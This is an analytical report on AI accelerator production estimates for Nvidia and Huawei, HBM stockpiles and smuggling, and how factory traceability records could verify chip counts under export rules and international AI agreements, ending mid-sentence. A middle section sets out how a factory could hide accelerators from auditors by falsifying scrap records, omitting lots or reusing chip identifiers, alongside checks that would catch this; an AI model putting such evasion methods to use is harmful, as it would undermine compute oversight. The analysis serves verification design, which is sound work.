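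Huang's forecast of ten million Blackwells and Rubins by the end of 2026 may be slightly high. Epoch AI's figures imply that about 3.5 million Blackwells were sold through 2025. Subtracting the 7 percent that TrendForce attributes to Hopper from Epoch's 2026 estimate leaves another 5.5 million, for a total of nine million. Sales of unsold Blackwells already in stock could make up most of the difference.

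Estimates for 2026 differ most for Nvidia's Groq LPUs. TrendForce expected demand for several hundred thousand LPUs in 2026 and twice as many in 2027, but Samsung's reported 10,000 wafers a month would make about 480,000 LPUs a month. The reported wafer totals fit the forecast much better if they are annual, and LPUs would then add only about 1 percent to Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

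## Huawei's Ascend chips: an estimate upset by stockpiles and substitutes

Huawei has not disclosed totals like Nvidia's, so analysts can only check estimates of Ascend production against one another, reported plans and teardowns. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis predicted that a shortage of HBM would cut Huawei's output from 805,000 accelerators that year to 300,000 or fewer in 2026, unless it got more foreign HBM. A year later, Epoch AI put the 2026 figure at 1.5 million. SemiAnalysis seems to have been roughly right about how many Ascends would contain Chinese HBM, but most of Huawei's output did not depend on that memory.

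### SemiAnalysis's model

SemiAnalysis started from stockpiles of more than 2.9 million compute dies made by TSMC and 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Huawei's 910B uses one of these dies and its 910C uses two. Each 910C also uses eight HBM stacks, so the memory was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Together these would contain 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. At the 80 percent packaging yield Epoch AI assumes for Huawei, making them would have taken 2.5 to 2.8 million dies. The TSMC dies alone could therefore have supplied both years' production, although SMIC was also making Ascend dies.

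SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out by mid-2026 but thought SMIC could more than replace them. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made over five million 910Cs in 2026. But SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, and CXMT to make only about two million stacks in 2026. That is enough for 250,000 910Cs, and SemiAnalysis gave a range of 250,000 to 300,000.

This forecast was conditional and did not set an upper bound. SemiAnalysis said that smuggled HBM would raise the number. It also considered slower kinds of memory but dismissed them as unsuitable for leading language models.

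### How Huawei got the dies and the memory

According to Epoch AI, Huawei got around US export controls in 2024 by buying roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after a diverted die was discovered, according to the news aggregator Particle News. In October 2025 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910C and found TSMC dies and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

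A teardown can show where an accelerator's parts came from, but not how many of them Huawei has. The House Select Committee on China (2025), in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary, also gave a figure of nearly three million TSMC chips. The reported spending of $500 million is consistent with that figure. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, it would buy 50,000 wafers, with room for about four million 910C dies. A yield of 73 percent would give 2.9 million working dies.

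SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks. The US government announced restrictions on HBM sales to China on December 2, 2024, and Samsung shipped seven million stacks before full compliance was required on December 31. That was enough memory for 875,000 910Cs, more than SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to make in all of 2025. An analyst who estimated 2025 production from 2025 imports would have missed these stacks.

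*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports that SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. This may be true even though the 910C contained SK Hynix memory, because HBM also reached Huawei through other companies. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung's Chinese customers passed their HBM stacks on to Huawei. An analyst would need total HBM sales to China to find this memory, since a list of sales to Huawei would not include it.

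### The official estimate of 200,000

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. SemiAnalysis called the figure "significantly off the mark".

Kessler's reference to capacity fits Epoch AI's suggestion that the department may have counted only accelerators made entirely in China. Making 200,000 910Cs would take 400,000 dies. SemiAnalysis's 805,000 Ascends contained about 1.46 million dies, and the TSMC stockpile could have supplied the remaining million or so. However, Kessler also said that most or all of the 200,000 would go to companies in China, which sounds more like a forecast of output. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported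 the figure as the number Huawei would be able to make.

The figures available for 2025 count different things:

| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 200,000 or fewer | Production capacity |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | All Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |

The 300,000 figure follows from Bloomberg's report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level. It is less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the same product. If Huawei made 350,000 fewer 910Cs in 2025 than SemiAnalysis estimated, the unused HBM would still be in stock, and Huawei could use it to make 350,000 more in 2026.

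By December 2025, US officials were reportedly using much higher estimates. The House committee's letter cites a Bloomberg report that officials considered estimates of 910C capacity reaching "a few million" in 2026 when they decided to allow H200 sales to China. The method behind those estimates isn't public, but they are closer to SemiAnalysis's figure of over five million for logic alone than to its forecast of at most 300,000 with Chinese HBM. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, asked for a briefing on the evidence.

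### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI adds up the accelerators that each source of memory could support. The last column uses the H100-equivalent ratings given earlier:

| Product | Memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Probably not HBM | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
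| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

**The stockpile.** Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million foreign stacks, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory used in late 2024 and 2025, for about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 percent, these used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would make

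2.8 million × 0.8 / 8 = 280,000 910Cs

Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it thinks Huawei used smuggled HBM in 2025, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

The result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stockpile. It would fall from 280,000 to 150,000 if that share was 70 percent instead of 80, and rise to 540,000 if Huawei received every stack.

To estimate smuggled HBM, Epoch AI takes the unusual increase in revenue at two distributors that analysts suspect of involvement and divides it by $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative, and the price is one source of uncertainty. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said that a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year, which is $111 to $167 per gigabyte for a stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes. Epoch AI estimates that there was enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 950DTs, but at the broker's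 price the same revenue would buy enough for only 7,000 to 11,000. The distributors probably charged less than street prices, so the true number could be anywhere between the two estimates.

Half of Epoch AI's total comes from Huawei's reported plan to ship 750,000 950PRs. Capacity, a trade publication, reports the same target for Huawei's new inference chip. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But the Journal's figure is also Huawei's expectation, so the match is weak evidence of how many chips the factories have produced.

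### What memory is in the 950PR?

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, for three reasons:

- **Bandwidth.** The 950PR and the 910C both have 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 950PR's is only half as fast. The 950DT gets about 1 terabyte per second from each of its four HBM stacks, while the 950PR gets 1.6 terabytes per second in total.
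- **Layout.** A purported photograph shows what seem to be memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM.
- **Timing.** Huawei was mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made very little HBM but plenty of LPDDR.

There is less evidence for Huawei's description. The company does design HBM. According to Faisal (2026), in *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins*, it will present a custom version with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, at a chip conference in February 2027. But that design is weak evidence about a product that was already in mass production a year earlier. Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, notes that Huawei ships its own HBM, but does not name the manufacturer.

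The amount of memory in the 950PR is also hard to explain if it is HBM. The 750,000 950PRs need 96 million gigabytes, while the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM need 23 million. Huawei's supply of Chinese HBM would have to be about five times what Epoch AI estimates.

Both descriptions could be partly right. Epoch AI suggests that CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that follows neither the HBM nor the LPDDR standard. For a production estimate, the name matters less than whether the memory competes with HBM for the same stacking lines. A teardown could show how the memory is built.

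### CXMT's HBM production

CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2025, according to Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*. They expect HBM to use about 30,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

Epoch AI treats these figures as exit rates and allows five months from wafer start to finished accelerator. With these adjustments, it estimates that 2026's accelerators use the equivalent of about 90,000 wafers, a quarter of the 360,000 that 30,000 a month would provide.

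With 500 memory dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, and eight dies per stack, 90,000 wafers could make 5.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's output and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker that it assumes produces a tenth as much as CXMT. Those stacks would be enough for 1.2 million 950DTs if nothing failed. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 implies that about 20 percent of the potential output survives every step.

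Such a low yield is plausible. CXMT's yield for HBM3E is 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, according to two people cited in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). One of them said that CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3 in testing.

Reports differ on when CXMT began producing HBM3E. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported at the end of August that CXMT was already making small quantities. Reuters reported in late October that the company had sent samples to customers and expected limited production within two months. Both reports could be right if the early output came from small trial runs. But with a five-month delay, wafers started in November would not become accelerators until about April 2027, so any 950DTs finished in 2026 need memory that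 CXMT or XMC made earlier.

Downing wrote in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. The 240,000 950DTs would contain almost a million stacks, so Epoch AI's estimate may be too high. If Huawei made no 950DTs, its 2026 total would fall to 1.26 million accelerators, and their combined computing power would be 14 percent lower.

### What the HBM forecast got right and wrong

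SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM, and Epoch AI now estimates 240,000. The figures are close partly by luck. SemiAnalysis expected two million stacks to go into 910Cs, which use eight each. Epoch AI's estimate involves less memory, but it is for 950DTs, which use only four stacks each. The two estimates also aren't independent, because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers.

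SemiAnalysis also said Huawei could not make even one million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make only 750,000 with HBM of any origin. Its estimated total passes a million because it includes the 950PR, which uses slower memory, the kind of substitute SemiAnalysis had dismissed. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill, where bandwidth matters less, though slower memory may well be unsuitable for much of the work SemiAnalysis had in mind.

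| Estimate for 2026 | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 200,000–240,000 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Epoch AI, all HBM | 750,000 | 501,000 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

SemiAnalysis's forecast was a fifth or less of Epoch AI's total when counted in accelerators, and about a quarter when measured in computing power. The error hardly matters for comparing Huawei with Nvidia. Huawei would have about 1 percent of Nvidia's estimated computing power for 2026 under the forecast, and just under 4 percent under Epoch AI's total. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei reaches only 6 percent. But a count of accelerators in China based on the forecast would have been too low by more than a million.

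Computing power would also grow more slowly than the number of accelerators. If a 910B has half the computing power of a 910C, SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 Ascends for 2025 is equivalent to about 576,000 H100s. In 2026, Huawei's output would then rise by 53 percent measured in H100-equivalents, compared with 86 percent measured in accelerators.

A valid upper bound would have needed a term for every source of memory:

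N ≤ (S + C + F) / m + A

S is the number of HBM stacks in stock, C is the number produced in China, F is the number newly supplied from abroad, and m is the minimum number per accelerator. A is the maximum number of accelerators that use no HBM. In September 2025, nobody could put a firm limit on F, and only logic and packaging capacity limited A. The result would have been at least as high as SemiAnalysis's logic figure of five million, which is more than three times Epoch AI's later estimate. The forecast was much tighter because it assumed that F and A were zero.

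### Huawei's supply in late 2026

At its Connect conference in September, Huawei admitted that it still could not make enough accelerators to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). It also brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters.

Huawei's 950DT card now costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent more than the company quoted two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, so dividing Huawei's sales by that figure would now give almost twice the true number of accelerators.

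Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026, so the stockpile should matter less from 2027, though smuggling may become more important. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. An estimate based on Huawei's own HBM purchases would miss accelerators built with memory that customers supply. An estimate based on revenue could also be too low, because these customers would presumably pay Huawei less for each card.

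## Factory records that could replace estimates with counts

Outsiders have to estimate yields, stockpiles and who gets which wafers, but manufacturers know. They track wafers, and often individual dies, to find out why chips fail. Inspectors could use the same records to count accelerators, if the records are complete and not falsified.

### Records from wafer to package

Wafers move through a factory in lots, usually of 25. A manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the production line, logs when each lot started, which machines processed it and how many wafers it lost.

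Wafer testing adds a wafer map, a grid with one cell for each die. Each cell holds a bin code, a number for a pass, a lower grade or a type of failure. In an example from the software vendor Critical Manufacturing's manual, a map of 520 dies belongs to a numbered lot. The software can update the lot's quantity automatically when a bin code changes. Critical Manufacturing's *Substrate Map* lists separate maps for bin codes, device identifiers and transfers. But mapping is an optional module, so a factory could run the system without it.

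A die also needs an identifier that survives dicing. The manufacturer can encode a unique number by blowing microscopic fuses, like those that disconnect faulty compute units, and a tester can read it years later. Dies without this electronic chip identification (ECID) are harder to follow, but the assembly machines can log the position each die came from and the package it went into. Huntley covers this case in *Single Device Traceability in Assembly without ECID*.

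Assembly records can link the compute dies and HBM stacks to a package. The final test log gives each package's result, and scrap records list what the factory threw away and why. Packagers can also print a code on the outside of each package. The packaging company UTAC's *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023) recommends such codes for monitoring inventory and for tracing faults in cars, where customers demand traceability for every component.

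### The SEMI standards

SEMI, the chip-equipment industry's association, publishes standards that let machines and companies exchange these records. The main one for maps is E142, the *Specification for Substrate Mapping* (2005), which defines the data needed to report, store and transmit maps of wafers, frames, strips and trays. Companies can therefore use the same format to track a die from the wafer to the film frame that holds it during dicing, and then to a tray. The current version dates from 2024. Sun's *Standard for Substrate Mapping Recently Updated* describes a revision that added reels of tape and circuit boards.

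SEMI's T series covers device identification. T19, *Specification for Device Marking* (2011), covers unique codes on anything from a bare die to a packaged device. T23, *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain*, covers tracking a device by its identifier through manufacturing, testing and assembly to the final system. A customer with a failed chip can use the identifier to request the production data. SEMI also sells T25, a standard for keeping traceability data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter.

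These standards make records easier to join, but they don't ensure that the records are accurate or joined correctly. SEMI acknowledges in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* (Sun, 2026) that the coordinates in wafer-test data depend on the test machine and its settings, and probably don't match E142's. Assembly machines use only the E142 coordinates. If nobody converts between the two systems, an auditor could match a die in a package to the wrong test result. SEMI planned to vote on a standard for the conversion in August and September 2026.

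Another gap is deliberate. While drafting T23, SEMI explained that foundries would send their reports straight to the chip's designer, bypassing the packager, because the designer might not want the packager to know what each die does. The designer may then be the only company with the chip's whole history. An auditor would do better to collect the foundry's and packager's records separately and join them by identifier, since a false entry would then have to appear in both to go unnoticed.

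### An audit of one lot

A hypothetical lot has 25 wafers, each with 60 large dies, for an accelerator that uses two dies and eight HBM stacks. One wafer breaks during fabrication, so 1,440 dies reach wafer test and 1,008 of them pass, a yield of 70 percent. Dicing damages 8 of the good dies, and 40 are stored in the die bank. The other 960 go into 480 packages, of which 456 pass the final test. By the day of the audit, the company has shipped 440 accelerators and has 16 in stock.

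| Where the dies are | Dies |
|---|---|
| On the broken wafer | 60 |
| Failed at wafer test | 432 |
| Damaged in dicing | 8 |
| In the die bank | 40 |
| In 24 failed packages | 48 |
| In 16 accelerators in stock | 32 |
| In 440 accelerators shipped | 880 |
| Total | 1,500 |

The general rule is

unexplained dies = opening stock + dies started − scrap − dies shipped − closing stock

Here the result is zero. In the separate balance for HBM, the packaging line used 3,840 stacks, of which 3,648 are in good accelerators and 192 are in failed packages.

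If someone steals ten dies from the die bank, the records still show 40 but a recount finds 30. If the dies go missing between wafer test and packaging, a transfer map shows them leaving the wafer, but no assembly record contains their identifiers. Simple theft therefore leaves a gap at a particular stage, so a company that wants to hide accelerators has to falsify the records to keep the balance at zero.

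### How a factory could hide accelerators

Suppose a factory runs 100 lots like this one, which produce 45,600 accelerators, and hides 100 of those accelerators. At a packaging yield of 95 percent, the hidden accelerators required about 210 dies.

The factory could record the 210 dies as failures at wafer test, which would lower the reported yield from 70 percent to 69.85 percent. If yields normally vary between lots with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the average of 100 lots has a standard error of 0.3 points, twice the size of the drop, so an auditor who looked only at yields would see nothing wrong. Understating a 70 percent yield by one point would hide about 84,000 of Nvidia's estimated 5.9 million accelerators for 2026.

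Dies hidden this way still need memory, and the factory would have to explain where 840 HBM stacks went. It could avoid this by recording 100 good accelerators as failures at the final test instead. The reported packaging yield would fall from 95 to 94.8 percent, and the factory would record both the dies and the memory as scrap.

A bolder method is to omit an entire lot of wafers from the records. The remaining records would be consistent, so the balance could not reveal the omission. An auditor would need other evidence, such as records of blank wafer purchases or logs from individual machines.

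The factory could also give a hidden accelerator the identifier of one that it had scrapped or already declared. A printed code is easy to copy, and although a fused number is harder to change afterwards, whoever programs the fuses could program the same number twice. Detecting the fraud would require a register of installed chips as well as factory records, to show whether the same number appears in two data centres or a number on the scrap list appears in a working machine.

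### Checks that don't depend on the factory's word

**Recounts and scrap custody.** An inspector can pick scrap entries at random and ask to see the items. If a share f of the entries is false, the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is about

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

In the first fraud, 210 of about 43,400 recorded wafer-test failures are false, so the inspector needs to check about 620 dies. In the second, 100 of 2,500 recorded package failures are false, so 74 checks are enough. Both frauds are too small to notice in the yields.

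This only works if the factory keeps its scrap in sealed storage until the inspector has chosen the sample. The inspector also has to read the identifiers and retest some of the parts. Otherwise the factory could fill the gaps with dead dies from elsewhere.

**Tester time.** If a final test takes 30 minutes, the 48,000 packages from these lots need 24,000 tester hours. Testing 105 secret packages would add about 50 hours, which would be hard to distinguish from repeat tests and repairs. But a secret production line half the size of the declared one would need another 12,000 hours. Tester logs, or the number of testers the factory has bought, could therefore expose large unreported production but not small diversions.

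An auditor can check HBM purchases by comparing memory makers' shipment records with the number of stacks in packages, scrap and storage. Because these are counts, the auditor could notice a discrepancy of 840 stacks out of 384,000, whereas the earlier dollar-based estimates of HBM use could easily be wrong by 10 percent. Substrate purchases provide a similar check that also covers accelerators without HBM, such as Nvidia's LPU. This kind of check is weaker when one company, such as Samsung, controls several inputs.

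The packaging line is a good place for cameras or inspectors, because they could count the packages leaving it without seeing the chip's design.

Most of these methods are already used in other fields. Financial auditors recount samples of a company's inventory, and nuclear inspectors use seals, cameras and random measurements. From 1988, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk under an arms-control treaty. AI chip manufacturers already use traceability records for quality control, but inspections to verify production have only been proposed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Six include tracking chip production, but only three include inspecting chip factories. Five include tamper-proof cameras, which the paper lists as a way to monitor how chips are used rather than how many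 are made. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests on-site inspections to check that a factory makes no more than a permitted number of chips. Scrap custody, tester hours and purchase comparisons have no known track record as checks on AI chip production.

### What US rules already require

The nearest thing to a legal production count is in a US export-control rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The Bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Its rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in one of these ways:

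1. The Bureau has approved the chip's designer, or the designer counts as "authorized". Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and agree to supply information for reports.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside those embargoed countries, and attests that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
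3. One of 24 approved packaging and testing companies makes the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Under the rule, the transistor count is the die's area multiplied by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At an illustrative density of 100 million per square millimetre, 30 billion transistors correspond to 300 square millimetres, well under half the area of a die at the reticle limit.

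Foundries must report to the Bureau every quarter on the controlled chips they sell to authorized designers. The report gives the designer, the product names and the quantity sold. The quantity is a count from the manufacturer rather than the designer. Foundries may count different units, however, because one that sells bare dies for packaging elsewhere might report a two-die product as two chips, while a foundry that does its own packaging would report it as one.

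However, the reports leave out approved designers. The first list had 33, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom, so the rule exempts the companies that design most of the world's accelerators. Packagers attest to transistor counts but don't have to report quantities. The Bureau can impose reporting requirements on approved designers and packagers that raise security concerns.

The exemption fits the rule's purpose, which is to catch suspicious customers. Foundries have to report on a form whether, among other things, the designer lacks a website, has ordered too many chips for its size or is paying too much. TSMC knew how many dies it had delivered to Sophgo, for example, but not that they were going to Huawei.

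The reports could soon cover even fewer chips, because designers that win approval drop out of them. Authorized designers originally had until April 13, 2026 to apply for approval, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31. After that, a designer can be authorized only for 180 days after applying. The Bureau expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

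A further rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives designers in higher-risk countries fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It took effect on November 19, 2026, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, designers can no longer rely on transistor counts if their offices or parent company are in China, Russia and other countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-owned shell companies from splitting a design into chips that each fall below the limit. The rule gives the Bureau more control over who can order chips, but it doesn't extend the quarterly counts to Nvidia or AMD.

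A separate rule covers licences to export certain accelerators to China. Applicants must state how many units of the product they have shipped in the United States, according to the Federal Register (2026). Exports to China and Macau cannot exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers, so the government needs both numbers. The rule also requires testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, which can choose its own representative sample, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The laboratory tests the chips' capabilities rather than counting them, but an inspector recounting scrap would also need to be free to choose which scrap to check.

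### Secrecy and cost

Yields and customer orders are among a chipmaker's most valuable secrets, and anyone who sees every pass and failure can calculate the yield. The Bureau notes that contracts can prevent even a foundry from analysing a customer's design files.

An audit of quantities needs only identifiers, test results and destinations, not the designs. SEMI presents its standards as a solution to companies' past unwillingness to share device data. A computer that both sides trust could keep yields confidential too, by checking the records and reporting only the number of accelerators and whether the balance came to zero. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses a similar arrangement for AI training, in which a trusted data centre re-runs a declared computation and reports only whether it matches. It warns that the necessary security could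 be hard to achieve. A trusted computer also can't verify that the records it receives are true, so the physical checks would still be necessary.

Chipmakers may object to the cost too. In comments to a US standards agency, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed "even well-meaning efforts" that could add requirements and compliance costs for its members (SIA, 2025). That objection is stronger for companies that would have to install new tracking systems than for factories that already keep the records and would only need to give an auditor a copy.

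### How many sites, and what about secret ones?

The Bureau gave the reporting duty to foundries because few companies can make these chips, while many more design them. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise argue that monitoring is feasible because only a handful of factories, packaging plants and HBM producers matter. But one accelerator can pass through a foundry, a memory maker and two packagers, possibly in different countries. If auditors checked only one site, the others could report whatever figures made the totals agree.

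An audit of factory records would miss undeclared factories. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex, but they expect this to change if breaking an agreement comes to require much less computing power. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes watching for new plants being built. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt production at any plant that inspectors could not monitor.

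The case for easy monitoring also relies on ASML being the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. That case is weaker for Huawei, because SMIC makes Ascend dies without those machines and many Ascends probably contain no HBM.

Undeclared production at a known factory is a more immediate worry than a secret plant. By SemiAnalysis's estimates, SMIC has at least three times the advanced capacity needed for Ascend chips. It could label extra Ascend lots as phone processors, and the paperwork would look normal. But an inspector who pulled wafers from the line at random could tell the two apart by eye, because a wafer has room for about 143 Ascend 950 dies or about 460 Kirin phone processors.

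## What accuracy a chip balance needs from its production figure

A small percentage error in a production figure can be a large number of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for Nvidia's production in 2026 is 5.9 million accelerators. A 10 percent error in that estimate is 590,000 accelerators, or 2.3 million H100-equivalents at that year's average per accelerator. A 2 percent error is 118,000 accelerators, or 460,000 H100-equivalents.

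*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), defines large-scale AI development as using thousands of high-end chips for several months. It estimates that frontier projects in early 2025 used on the order of hundreds of thousands of chips. A 2 percent error in the production figure could therefore hide enough computing power for a project of that size.

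Other proposals use much smaller thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The limit also applies to memory, so five B300s would exceed it.

| Benchmark | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output |
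|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster under the draft treaty | 16 | 0.00007% |
| Data centre that intelligence agencies could probably find, according to the draft | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| Data centre that is hard to hide, according to the draft | 100,000 | 0.4% |
| Training a projected 10-trillion-parameter model in a year | 412,000 | 1.8% |

The last row comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring the chips used in AI training.

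The draft treaty would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At half their peak 8-bit rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach that limit, while chips equivalent to 460,000 H100s would take 37 minutes if they could all work together efficiently.

### How errors build up

A balance covers every chip still in use, so it adds up several years of production. If P is annual production and e is the percentage error, the error after T years is

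independent errors: e × P × √T

shared errors: e × P × T

An assumed price that is too high every year, for example, causes a shared error. Timing errors don't build up, because an accelerator missing from one year's count appears in the next. With constant production of 5.9 million and a 10 percent error, the totals are:

| Years | Timing error | Independent errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
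| 1 | 590,000 | 590,000 | 590,000 |
| 3 | 590,000 | 1.0 million | 1.8 million |
| 5 | 590,000 | 1.3 million | 3.0 million |

If the errors in yearly production estimates are independent, the error in the running total falls from 10 percent after the first year to 4.5 percent after five. But the error measured in chips still more than doubles, and how powerful a hidden cluster could be depends on that number.

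If every chip retired after five years, the shared error would level off at about three million. But owners of hidden chips could keep using them longer, and owners of declared chips could report false retirements. The draft treaty therefore counts broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

### Setting the production entry

In a worldwide balance, imports and exports cancel, leaving

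unexplained chips = produced − held − lost − retired

Even if every other entry in the balance is exact, the count of unexplained chips has the same error, in chips, as the production figure. Suppose that error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. They should investigate only if more than 1.64σ chips are unexplained. The chance of an investigation reaches 95 percent only when at least 3.29σ chips are hidden.

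| Standard deviation of the production figure | Hidden accelerators needed for a 95% chance of detection | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9 million | 7.6 million |
| 2% | 390,000 | 1.5 million |
| 0.1% | 19,000 | 76,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,900 | 7,600 |

With a 10 percent error, a third of the year's output would have to be missing for detection to be this likely. To detect 100,000 missing H100-equivalents, inspectors would need a production figure with a standard deviation of about 0.13 percent. No estimate based on wafers, memory or revenue is nearly that precise, so the production entry has to be a count, such as one from audited factory records.

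The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, or about four average Nvidia accelerators, so only a list of individual chips would suffice. Under the draft, countries would provide a register of the chips in every cluster above the threshold, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The treaty's executive council could also cap annual chip production, and enforcing a cap would require an accurate production count even if every chip's location were known.

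### Testing a declared figure

An estimate that is off by 10 or 20 percent can still reveal a declaration that is wrong by a third or more. The right test depends on whether the suspected lie is an overstatement or an understatement.

A company hiding accelerators would declare too few, and an upper bound on production can't reveal that. The packaging ceiling for Nvidia in 2025 was about 7.6 million accelerators. If Nvidia had declared five million, it would have been below that ceiling, but also well below the 6.5 million implied by its estimated sales and unsold stock.

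A lower bound based on revenue is more useful here. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million accelerators in 2025. If prices were up to 15 percent higher than it assumed, the same revenue would imply sales of at least about 3.9 million. A declaration of three million sales would then be implausible, but one of four million would be consistent with the bound, even if the true number was 4.5 million.

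Upper bounds can catch overstatement, which is tempting when a larger total brings a larger allowance. Under the US licensing rule for China, for example, higher US shipments allow more exports to China. A declaration that passes both tests is only plausible, because it could still omit hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

### Revealing an undeclared producer

A producer that declares nothing still needs wafers, memory and packaging. An analyst can look for such a producer by subtracting all known uses of an input from its total supply and asking who took the rest.

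The best example is HBM in late 2024. Epoch AI could not attribute about $2.65 billion of the fourth quarter's $7.5 billion supply, or about 36 percent, to Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. In the next quarter, the unattributed share fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million. The United States restricted HBM sales to China between the two quarters, and Chinese companies had reportedly stockpiled memory before the deadline.

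The amounts fit this explanation well. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, Samsung's reported December shipments to China were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. Without them, the unattributed share would have been 13 to 17 percent, about the same as in the following quarter. Epoch AI argues that such a large gap would be surprising if it were only noise in its model.

But the gap could also have come from errors in the model:

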